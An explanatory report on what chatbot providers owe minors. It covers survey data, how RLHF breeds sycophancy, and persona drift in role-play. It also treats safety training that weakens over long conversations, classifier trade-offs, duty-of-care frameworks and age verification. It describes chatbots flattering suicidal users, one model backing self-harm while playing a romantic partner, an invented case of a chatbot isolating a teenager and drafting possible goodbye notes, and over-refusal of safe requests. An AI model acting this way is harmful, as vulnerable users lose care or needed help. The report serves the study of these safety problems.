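# What AI Companies Owe Users, Especially Children, When Chatbots Give Dangerous Answers

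## How chatbots come to give dangerous answers to children

A consumer chatbot is an AI chatbot that a company offers to the public. That company is the chatbot's provider, whether or not it also trained the underlying language model. Some chatbots are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Others, such as Character.AI and Replika, are companions, which let people talk to a character with a name and a personality. Minors, meaning users under 18, use chatbots for much the same reasons as adults do. They may be bored, want help with homework, have questions about their bodies or have quarrelled with friends. In a small share of conversations, they bring up thoughts of suicide.

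A reply counts as a harmful output if it encourages or enables serious injury, or fails to discourage it. The person in danger may be the user, as when a chatbot agrees with a despairing teenager that nobody would miss them, or someone else, as when a chatbot gives a person with a grievance usable instructions for a weapon. A provider's aim with a suicidal user is to keep the conversation going and steer it towards a person who can help, whereas its aim with a would-be attacker is to withhold information that might be harmless in almost anyone else's hands. Neither danger is hypothetical. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and chatbots have reportedly answered questions about pathogens and poisons.

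### How many minors use chatbots, and what for

Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but many children ignore it. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which draws on a national survey by the American charity Common Sense Media, reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds have used one. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on a separate survey in March 2026, gives a higher figure for children aged 9 to 12, at 58% compared with "nearly half" in the later survey. The later survey asked about free time, so some children may have left out schoolwork.

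Some parents don't know that their teenagers use chatbots. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. Nearly a third of the teenagers used one every day, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

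Figures on companion use and mental health advice need more careful reading. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, from Common Sense Media, counts anyone who had tried one even once. For advice, the most useful figure is the 19.2% in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), though the sample includes people up to age 21, and the adults were more likely than the youngest respondents to have sought advice. In an earlier survey by the same team, 13.1% of 1,058 respondents had sought such advice (HealthDay, 2025). The two surveys seem to have worded the question differently, which may explain part of the rise.

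The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) reports far more emotional use, but its students came from schools and districts enrolled with the foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, and do not represent the whole country. NTD's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports the results of a large survey in England and Wales by the Youth Endowment Fund, which works to prevent youth violence.

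| Source | Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 aged 9–17, US | 2026 | 65% have used AI in their free time |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9–17, US | March 2026 | 67% have used a chatbot |
| Pew Research Center | 1,458 aged 13–17, US | Sept–Oct 2025 | 64% use chatbots; 12% for emotional support or advice |
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 aged 13–17, US | April–May 2025 | 72% have used a companion at least once |
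| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 aged 12–21, US | Nov 2025 | 19.2% have used a chatbot for mental health advice |
| The Jed Foundation | over 5,500 students aged 9–17, US | Oct 2025–April 2026 | more than half use AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed |
| NTD | nearly 11,000 aged 13–17, England and Wales | 2025 | 25% have used a chatbot for mental health support |

Young users mostly describe ordinary benefits. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026) that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. A 17-year-old in Massachusetts uses it to put her tasks in order when she has too many. Education Week (2025) reported that among teenagers who had used AI companions, about a third did so for social interaction, about a third for entertainment, and roughly one in five to practise conversation.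 The Jed Foundation surveyed people aged 13 to 24 and found that 65% of those using AI for their mental health had turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in.

McBain and colleagues found that 91.7% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice considered it somewhat or very helpful. These ratings measure how the advice felt, and flattering advice also feels good. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* found that short-term relief was common but did not reliably lead to good experiences over time.

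Most of the adolescents in the survey by McBain and colleagues (63.3%) had told nobody that they were asking a chatbot, so often no adult can notice a bad answer. Students who use AI when in distress also report more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, although the Jed Foundation's Kayla Anderson warned in the interview with NPR that the data cannot show which causes which. Providers need not settle that question before acting, because even if chatbots cause none of the distress, the young people who write to them about it include more than the usual share of those at risk.

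### From a message to a reply

Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model, a program that calculates how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a given text. To answer a message, the chatbot's software gives the model a single text containing the provider's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. The model selects a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

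The probability that a chatbot will give a particular reply comes from two stages of training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages in terms of characters. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, which enables it to write as almost any character found there. In post-training, the developer narrows these characters to one, a helpful and harmless assistant. Post-training makes dangerous replies improbable after the kinds of conversation the developer thought to train on, but it doesn't install a list of forbidden answers, and the probability may be different after a more unusual conversation.

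Providers therefore add other safeguards, which are measures that make harmful output less likely or limit its consequences. The most basic is training. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Such training is based on written rules of behaviour, such as the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to treat different kinds of requests. A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, can adjust the model's behaviour without retraining.

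Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that run alongside the chatbot and score messages or accounts for a property such as self-harm risk, weapons content or probable age. They can examine what the user writes, what the chatbot is about to send, or both. Anthropic explains that when a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts in a conversation with Claude, a banner with helplines appears. On ChatGPT, classifiers also block some replies outright. Account settings allow a stricter standard for some users. ChatGPT, for example, applies stronger blocking to known minors, and parents can link their account to a teenager's. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also describes trained human reviewers who read flagged conversations in context, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss what the user meant.

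A provider that builds its companion chatbot on another company's model inherits most of the model's training, but it still controls the system prompt, classifiers, accounts and reviewers.

### Why harmful replies get through

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, comes from post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give replies that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with its users.

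Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In an idealised version of the procedure, training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favors higher-scoring replies. Suppose a user has made a mistake, and before training the model is equally likely to agree with it or correct it. If the agreeing reply scores one point higher and β is 1, its probability rises from 50% to 73%. If β is 3, it rises to 95%. A slight preference among raters for agreement can therefore make the chatbot agree with users' mistakes most of the time.

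Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement over correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Corrections scored higher on average for most questions, but agreement scored higher for roughly 30–40%. Selecting the top-scoring reply from many candidates made agreement more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the others. These were quiz questions, with nobody in distress. Raters may well find it harder to reward a reply that contradicts someone who is suffering, even when that person's belief is mistaken, such as "nobody would miss me".

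Companies cannot simply train chatbots to agree less, because agreeableness and warmth have much the same source. Anthropic had its late-2025 models continue older conversations that might have become sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37% of them and Claude Opus 4.5 in 10%. Some of the conversations may have needed no correction, so the difference between the models is more informative than either figure. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back harder, and found that this could seem excessive to users.

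Role-play can also bypass the training. If the assistant is one of many characters a model can produce, a conversation can bring out a different one. Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three openly available models while each played up to 275 characters, and found a direction in that activity that tracks how close the model is to its usual assistant character. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to that character when the topic was coding but drifted away when the user showed emotional vulnerability, even though the user wasn't trying to trick them. In one simulation, which Anthropic also describes, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B began acting as the user's romantic partner and then supported the user's thoughts of self-harm. Keeping the model's internal activity within its normal range prevented that reply. The users were simulated and the models are no longer new,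 but the finding is a concern for companion products, because their providers ask the model to play a different character from the first message.

Long conversations can weaken safeguards even when the chatbot is not playing a role. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. Anthropic's models also scored lower in longer tests. On single messages with a clear risk, Anthropic judged the replies of Claude Opus 4.5 appropriate 98.6% of the time, and those of the older Opus 4.1 97.2%. In conversations of several turns, the scores were 86% and 56%. The longer tests are also more demanding, so length cannot account for the whole drop, but single-message tests alone would have made the two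 models look nearly equal. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported a 50% improvement in safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but did not give the starting rate.

In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied which boundaries chatbots breach first. They used a language model to play 50 invented patients, who talked to three commercial chatbot models for up to 20 turns. The first breach came after 9.21 turns on average when the patients kept to a script, and after 4.64 when they adapted to the chatbot's replies. The most common breach was a promise of certainty, such as "you will definitely be fine". The study is interesting because it shows how kind these breaches can sound, though many fall well short of a harmful output.

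Nobody could tell the purpose of some requests from the words alone. A pupil who wants help with a farewell letter may be changing schools or planning suicide. A question about a famous poisoning may come from a crime novelist or, very rarely, from someone who intends to poison a person. Earlier messages sometimes make the purpose clear, but sometimes they are in another conversation. People also don't say at the start what kind of conversation it will be. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that many who get mental health support from chatbots did not begin with that in mind.

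An invented case shows how the four causes can combine. A 14-year-old asks a chatbot for practice questions before a test and mentions that she is scared. It tells her she will definitely pass. The next evening she writes that she failed and that her friends went out without her, and it replies that they don't deserve her. She asks it to talk like an older brother, and in that role it promises to always be there. She says she hasn't told her mother, who would only worry, and it says that keeping this between them makes sense for now. Then she asks for help writing short thank-you notes to a few people, in case she doesn't see them for a while, and it drafts the notes without asking what she means.

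A reviewer who saw only that last request would find nothing wrong with it. But the full conversation shows that the chatbot has turned her against her friends, approved of her silence at home and helped her write what may be goodbyes.

### The cost of catching more

A classifier meant to detect conversations involving a crisis can miss someone who is at risk (a false negative) or flag someone who is not (a false positive). Because these conversations are rare, even an accurate classifier produces many more false positives than one might expect.

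Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations involve a user at risk, and that a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It finds 90 and misses 10. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If the provider lowers the score needed to raise a flag, the classifier might catch 97 of the 100 but wrongly flag 3% of the others. It would then find seven more conversations involving a user at risk, but raise 1,998 more false alarms.

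Chatbots can also be too cautious. They over-refuse when they decline requests they could have answered safely and usefully, such as a teenager's question about how to support a friend who self-harms. This harms people who have nobody else to ask. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on topics around suicide, though these were single test messages that its own staff had designed to be harmless.

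How much a false positive matters depends on what the flag triggers. If it brings up a banner with a helpline number, 999 people see something they did not need. If it alerts their parents or sends police to their homes, the same error rate may be indefensible.

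## Settling what the company owes, and to whom

What a provider owes to the people its chatbot affects determines how many missed crises and false alarms it may accept. The usual term for such an obligation is a duty of care, a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm from one's conduct. Two hypothetical users help to show how far it extends. A 15-year-old tells a general-purpose assistant late at night that she can't see the point of going on. An adult asks how a dangerous pathogen spreads and, a few messages later, how somebody could make it spread more easily.

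### Can anyone be responsible for words that nobody wrote?

No employee of the provider writes or approves the replies these two receive. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody whom society can justly hold responsible for what it does. He holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. A learning machine fits neither case, because its maker has not fixed its behaviour and its operator cannot predict it. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery, and then runs into a small child. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

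*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies the argument to chatbots that people use as counsellors. Engineers, product designers, platform owners and regulators all influence a reply, but none controls it, so each can blame the complexity of the system. According to *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026), the burden then tends to fall on users, who must judge the advice themselves when they may be in no state to do so.

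Two of Matthias's own footnotes suggest a solution. In one, he allows that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warning of its dangers. In the other, he concedes that the manufacturer can predict errors statistically, but dismisses this because a statistic is no guarantee. But a duty of care has never required a guarantee. A drug company cannot tell which patients will react badly to a medicine, but if it knows that one in 10,000 will, it should warn doctors and look for a safer dose. Chatbot providers are in a similar position, and they usually have more control than Matthias's manufacturers because they can change or withdraw a model after releasing it.

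Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The company shaped the die and is responsible for risks it knew or should have known about, even though it does not choose how any one throw lands. It can be responsible for a reply nobody intended if deliberate decisions made that category of harm foreseeable. Hilbert discusses a companion chatbot whose affectionate messages feature in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Hilbert argues that although nobody gave the chatbot the goal of encouraging suicide, somebody chose to design intimate engagement and a lasting persona, and to offer them to vulnerable users without safeguards.

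Hilbert divides responsibility among those who set the training goal, those who train the model, the company that deploys it, the user, and whoever should be watching for harm afterwards. A user who gets around reasonable safeguards takes on a larger share, but if the safeguards were poor, the company keeps some. The size of each share is much harder to determine, and Hilbert lists it among the problems that existing law cannot yet handle.

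Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the problem with AI is too much responsibility rather than too little. The article opens with Amazon's Alexa telling a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Kiener argues that anyone who helped to cause a harm, and had an obligation to guard against it, must answer for it even if they did nothing wrong. A careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation, and would insult them by saying it had nothing to do with him. Each person's responsibility stays the same when others share it. So if a chatbot has contributed to a death, the provider owes the family an account of what the chatbot wrote, which safeguards responded and why the company had thought them sufficient.

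This is a modest kind of responsibility. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes being answerable from being blameworthy, and allows for blame only if the answer is inadequate. Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not recognise responsibility without fault. Philosophers who reject it can still accept Hilbert's argument, which requires only that the company could have foreseen the kind of harm.

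### Five reasons to hold the provider responsible

The provider designed the product, or at least adapted someone else's model and chose to release it. This matters most for the 15-year-old, because in her case the design can create the danger. A chatbot trained to be too agreeable may confirm her belief that nobody would miss her. With the adult, the chatbot supplies knowledge and explains it well, but any intention to hurt people is his own. The provider's role in his case is closer to handing over a weapon than to starting a fight.

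The company can also foresee the harm. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which comes to 630,000 people if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. A company with such figures should expect users in crisis to write to its chatbot. Outsiders have given warnings too. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which ChatGPT gave detailed instructions on drug use and eating disorders to testers posing as vulnerable adolescents. The company can equally foresee that some people might misuse answers about pathogens. But nobody has comparable figures for how many of those who ask mean harm, so the provider must prepare for this kind of misuse even though it may never see a case.

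Whether the company can prevent the harm without an unreasonable burden depends on the precaution. For the 15-year-old, a warm reply that helps her reach another person takes almost no effort. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* reports that after Adam Raine's death, OpenAI said it was working on easier access to emergency services, ways to reach trusted contacts and stronger protections for teenagers. Announcing improvements after a death does not prove earlier carelessness, but it makes it hard to argue that nothing more was possible. Declining the adult's second question also takes the company little effort. The refusal mostly burdens researchers and students with good reasons to ask, and it protects him only partly because he may find the answer elsewhere.

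Profit alone is the weakest of the reasons, since a shop that profits from kitchen knives is not responsible for every stabbing. It matters more in deciding who should pay for precautions. A company that earns money from millions of conversations cannot fairly leave families to bear the cost of the few disastrous ones. Profit can also create a conflict of interest. If revenue rises with the time people spend chatting, the company gains when the 15-year-old keeps typing, even though she may need to put the phone down and wake somebody up. This conflict hardly arises with a question about pathogens, which earns the company next to nothing.

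The last reason is that some users are less able to protect themselves. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that children judge whether to trust information by surface cues such as confidence, and that cues such as empathy lead them to treat a system as a social being. A fluent, affectionate chatbot may therefore have more influence over a 15-year-old than over most adults. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) lists other vulnerable groups, including LGBTQ+ people, veterans and the elderly. The adult with the pathogen question may need no special protection, but the people an outbreak would infect are even less able to protect themselves than the teenager. They agreed to no terms of service and don't know that the conversation is taking place.

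### What four frameworks require

Negligence law turns several of these reasons into a test. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand decided *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while nobody was aboard. He reasoned that an owner is careless for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Strictly, P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. A helpline banner easily passes this test, because it costs so little that it need only rarely save a life. Harm can also be very rare and still justify expensive precautions. Hilbert gives the example of aircraft hijackings, of which the United States has had 256 since 1961, or about 0.00005% of departures, and which still justify costly security.

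*When AI causes harm* (Yahoudai and Washington-Rothbaum, 2026) reports that plaintiffs are already bringing negligence claims against AI developers. Courts are more hesitant to apply negligence law when a user harms somebody else, although some American courts have required therapists to protect people their patients threaten.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set a wider standard, which applies to every company in addition to national law but creates no new legal obligations. A company should avoid causing or contributing to harm to human rights, whether by acting or by failing to act. It should also try to prevent harm linked to its products through a business partner, even if it did not contribute to that harm. A developer that licenses its model to a companion app should therefore use any leverage it has over the app, such as the terms of the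 licence, to prevent harm. If it has no leverage and cannot get any, it should consider ending the relationship.

Companies are to meet this standard mainly through human rights due diligence, a continuing process of assessing possible harm, acting on the findings, checking whether the action works and reporting the results. Before giving its chatbot a more affectionate personality, for example, a provider would assess how this might affect suicidal users and consult young people or those who work with them, then check again after the launch. A company that finds it has contributed to harm should help to put it right. If it cannot deal with everything at once, it should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. Suicide and mass poisoning would therefore come well before rude or inaccurate replies. The principles are less helpful when rights conflict. Companies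 should respect both life and privacy, but the principles do not settle whether a provider should read the 15-year-old's messages.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) deals with this conflict more directly. The committee, which interprets the Convention on the Rights of the Child, asks governments to make companies assess their effects on children and publish the findings. The United States has never ratified the Convention, so for American companies the comment is more a moral standard than a legal one.

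The committee wants the best interests of the child to be a primary consideration in the design and management of digital services. Those interests include protection from risks such as the promotion of suicide, but also privacy and access to information. The committee opposes surveillance that is routine or done without the child's knowledge. It warns that monitoring can stop a child from contacting a helpline, and that a parent may be the source of the danger. It would therefore let children use online counselling without parental consent. A chatbot provider cannot simply claim that exemption, because the committee expects services that offer children psychological help to have trained staff and regulated oversight. But the reason for the exemption also applies to the 15-year-old, who might not write to anyone if she thought her parents would read it. The committee also wants protection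 to match a child's "evolving capacities", so restrictions that suit a 9-year-old may be excessive for a 17-year-old.

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), Yale law professor Jack Balkin describes an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties because of a relationship with another person. Doctors and lawyers are the familiar models, since they may not use people's confidences against them. Balkin and Zittrain argue that online businesses resemble doctors and lawyers in three ways: people can hardly do without them, they hold information that could hurt their users, and they can watch users far more closely than users can watch them. All of this is true of a chatbot to which a teenager has confided something she has told nobody else. A provider that used her loneliness to keep her talking would betray her trust, even if every reply were harmless.

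Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that the idea is adequate and fear that it encourages complacency about the power of online platforms and distracts from stronger regulation. The idea also offers little to people outside the relationship between a company and its users. A company loyal only to its users would want to help the adult with his question, so the duty to refuse him must have another basis.

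### The case for leaving responsibility with users and parents

One view is that a chatbot is a faster library, and its provider is no more responsible for a poisoning than a librarian who lends a book about poisons. Public libraries hold such books, along with books about epidemics and novels whose characters kill themselves. Librarians don't ask readers why they want them, and most people would think less of librarians who did. Almost every reader has a good reason, the public benefits from knowing how diseases spread, and a rule against lending anything a murderer could use would leave few books to lend. One practitioner interviewed by Cha and colleagues found it hard to say whether a chatbot's reply was appropriate, because young people "can easily just Google" the information.

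The comparison is sound for much of what chatbots do. A provider should answer the adult's first question, about how the pathogen spreads, roughly as an encyclopaedia would. But a chatbot, unlike a book, can adapt to one user's plan, correct his mistakes and answer his next question, or agree with a user that her life is worthless. The relevant measure is uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a chatbot gives someone beyond what other available sources give. Withholding a fact that appears at the top of any search achieves little. If a chatbot can turn scattered facts into a workable plan for someone who could not have made one alone, the uplift may be large even though every fact was public.

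Librarians also have duties to readers. A librarian who knew that a reader was suicidal and gave her a dangerous book without saying anything would have done something wrong. Free speech does not remove this moral duty, whatever courts decide about chatbots. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that in one case against Character.AI, a judge declined to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

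Others compare chatbots to tools. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) sets out the usual rule for things such as old cars, refrigerators and guns. The operator is responsible unless the machine departs from its specification, in which case the manufacturer may be. Under this rule, someone who uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning is responsible for it, which is plainly right. But the provider may be responsible when the chatbot itself malfunctions, as with Matthias's exploding candle. Companies publish specifications for their chatbots, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and a chatbot that encourages a child to die is not working as its maker intended.

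Even when a tool works as intended, its user is not necessarily the only person responsible. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) discusses the philosopher Bruno Latour's treatment of the slogans "guns kill people" and "people kill people", and concludes that when people and things act together, responsibility extends to everyone whose decisions contributed.

Parents are responsible for their children, too. They know the child, often pay for the phone and can set limits on its use, whereas the company may not know that the user is a child. Many parents would also resent a company that tried to raise their children for them. But parents can't supervise what they don't know about, and in the Pew survey more teenagers reported using chatbots than parents realised. The company also can't rely on the judgement of a user in a suicidal crisis, because the crisis may have impaired it. Holding a would-be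 attacker solely responsible assigns blame but does nothing to protect his victims.

The objection based on adults' rights is harder to answer. A nurse, a novelist and a man whose brother has died by suicide may all need frank information, and none of them will write freely if they think a stranger is reading. Adults who are in no danger may also want to talk about their own deaths. These rights limit how a provider may carry out its duty, but they do not remove it. Blocking a narrow class of technical detail leaves adults free to ask about almost anything. A provider should prefer the least intrusive step that is likely to work. An automated classifier intrudes less than a human reviewer, and a human reviewer intrudes less than a call to the user's family.

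Finally, restrictions can hurt people who have no other help. Cha and colleagues showed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners invented messages from vulnerable young people and real chatbot replies to them. Several objected to the refusals. One worried that a refusal would teach a lonely student that "you can never reach out for any type of support". Another called it irresponsible to leave a child with no follow-up. The practitioners judged single replies, and nobody could observe what happened to a child afterwards, so the interviews cannot show how much harm refusals do, but they give good reason to doubt that refusing is always the safe choice. A provider cannot meet its duty to the 15-year-old just by ending the conversation. But most of the practitioners also criticised replies that missed warning signs and gave potentially dangerous information, so a chatbot that keeps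 talking to her should still not answer everything she asks.

### Why danger to the user and danger to others create different duties

When a user is suicidal, the person in danger is the one reading the reply, so the provider can help her directly. It can respond kindly, ask what has happened and encourage her to contact someone. It may be the only one who knows she needs this, and ending the conversation gives up the chance to help her. The provider must still withhold information about methods that could make an attempt more likely to kill her, but it also owes her care and continued contact.

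The care a provider owes users varies with their age and vulnerability. A teenager may trust a confident answer too much, and adults have responsibilities towards her that they don't have towards a 40-year-old. The 40-year-old has a stronger claim to make his own decisions and to keep his family out of them. But he may also be confused, isolated or very ill, so the provider's duty to look after users doesn't end when they turn 18.

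The people whom a pathogen would infect are not in the conversation, so the provider's main way to protect them is to withhold the information that would make an attack possible. An adult user may accept some risks to his own health, but he has no right to accept risks on behalf of the people an attack would endanger. His age makes little difference, because the instructions are as dangerous in the hands of a 50-year-old as in those of a 15-year-old. Evidence that he works in a suitable laboratory would be a better reason to treat him differently.

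A mistaken refusal can also do more harm to a suicidal teenager than to a biology student. The student can usually ask a teacher for the one technical detail the chatbot withheld, but the teenager may have turned to the chatbot because she felt unable to ask anyone else.

Some conversations involve both dangers. A user who asks about a poison may want to kill himself or another person, and the chatbot may be unable to tell which. It should withhold the dangerous details and keep talking to him. A 15-year-old who asks about weapons may need help as much as the people around her need protection.

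### A comparison of expected harm

Some invented numbers show how the same policy can be right for one danger and wrong for the other. Suppose a provider receives a million conversations in which users mention suicidal thoughts. If the chatbot responds with care and keeps talking, 100 of these users later die by suicide. If it refuses to discuss the subject and ends the conversation, 130 do, so refusing leads to 30 more deaths.

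Now suppose that a million people ask how to make a pathogen spread more easily. One of them is planning an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and a full answer would raise his chance of success by one percentage point. The expected number of deaths from answering is the increase in probability multiplied by the loss:

0.01 × 10,000 = 100

Refusing also does harm, because it delays useful medical work by some of the other 999,999 people. If that delay leads to five deaths, refusing saves 95 lives on balance. In Hand's terms, the burden of the precaution is five lives and the expected loss without it is 100.

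The second result depends heavily on uplift. If a full answer raised the attacker's chance of success by only 0.05 percentage points, the expected number of deaths would fall to five, and refusing would save nobody on balance. People who agree about the ethics can still disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a particular question, because they may have different beliefs about how much the answer would help an attacker.

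A provider making this calculation could study what happens to suicidal users, but it has no reliable way to estimate how many people are planning an attack. The calculation treats a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths as equal to 100 separate deaths, although a society might reasonably take greater care to avoid a catastrophe. It leaves out injuries, grief and lost privacy, and it does not distinguish deaths the company helped to cause from deaths it failed to prevent. It also treats all suicidal users alike, although a reply that suits a 40-year-old may be wrong for a 15-year-old. A provider can allow for this only if it has some idea of the user's age.

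## Finding out which users are children

Age assurance covers every method of establishing a user's age, from asking for a date of birth to inspecting a passport. The least intrusive methods are also the easiest to fool. OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI therefore ask most users for little information and reserve intrusive checks for those whose age they doubt.

### From a typed birthday to a passport

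The simplest method is to ask users for their age or date of birth. This self-declaration gives the provider only one piece of personal information and locks out hardly any adults. But it protects only children who tell the truth, because a child who wants the adult product can lie. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media's autumn 2026 assessment, testers opened accounts as 13-, 17- and 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never asked any of them for proof of age.

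A phone's app store may have better information about a user's age, because a parent often sets up a child's account. Some US states now require app stores to verify ages and share them with developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the Claude mobile app blocks anyone whom Apple's or Google's store has identified as under 18. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to collect a document, but Apple or Google must hold the information. The method fails when the age on the store account doesn't match the user's. A teenager can get through by borrowing her mother's tablet. An adult can also be blocked because his father once entered the wrong birth year, and he then has to sort it out with Apple, Google or his father, because Anthropic cannot change the record.

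Parents can also identify a child directly by linking their ChatGPT account to the child's, but the teenager can refuse the link or remove it at any time. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but Common Sense Media found that it doesn't check for this at sign-up.

Age prediction uses behaviour and account data to infer whether a user is a minor. Character.AI's system looks at which kinds of characters a user talks to, along with other information from the site and from third parties, as TechYes reported. PiunikaWeb (2025) also lists login information and activity on the platform. According to The Verge Today, Anthropic flags users who mention in a chat that they are under 18, and in late 2025 it was building a system to detect subtler signs. Users don't have to submit anything, but the provider has to analyse the behaviour of all of them, and most are adults. The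 adults it restricts by mistake are likely to be those whose activity resembles a teenager's, such as a teacher preparing lessons for 12-year-olds or a father checking his daughter's algebra.

Facial age estimation software guesses a person's age from a selfie, without having to identify them. Claude's users can do this through the company Yoti, and ChatGPT's users through Persona. Faces change very little between 17 and 18, so the method is least reliable around the cutoff of 18. A provider can compensate by accepting only people who look older than that, for example at least 21. This stops more 17-year-olds, but it also turns away more 19-year-olds, who must then find an identity document. Adults who look young or have no camera need one too. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an error rate for these estimates on its help pages, so outsiders cannot judge how often they fail. Handing over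 a selfie is also riskier than giving a birthday, because people can't replace their faces after a leak.

Identity documents give the most reliable evidence of age. Persona reads the date of birth and compares the photograph with a selfie, which makes it harder for a teenager to use a parent's driving licence. OpenAI accepts only a valid, legible, government-issued document with a photograph, so this method shuts out adults who have none or whose passport has expired. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* notes that most people who fail can pass by retaking the photo in better light or using a different document. This method also intrudes most on privacy. The Miami Herald reports that a check on Claude can involve a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie photo or video, and a scan of the face's geometry, which Illinois law protects as biometric information.

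### How OpenAI predicts age

ChatGPT asks for an age at sign-up, and anyone who gives one under 18 gets extra safeguards immediately. OpenAI also runs a prediction model, which can override the age a user gives. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), which announced the system in January, lists the signals as the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and patterns of use over time. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, adds the general topics the user discusses. A three-week-old account used for algebra questions every afternoon might therefore score differently from one that an accountant has used at work for two years. OpenAI doesn't disclose the weight of each signal.

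If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter content settings. OpenAI also promises to "default to a safer experience" when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. The account stays open, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age.

An adult can then appeal through the account settings by sending Persona a live selfie, an identity document or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes the material within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the image or the document. If the person passes, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops predicting that user's age. Without verification, the prediction can change, so ChatGPT may switch a long-time user of the adult version to the teenage one.

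Adults who don't want OpenAI to guess their age from their behaviour can verify it in advance, although this option isn't available on every account. They must send a photograph of their face or their passport to another company.

The cautious default did not take effect when Common Sense Media tested it. Its testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. When this had no effect, they wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, but no account moved into the teenage version. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) quotes one reply that begins "At 13, people can also be at wildly different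 stages of growing."

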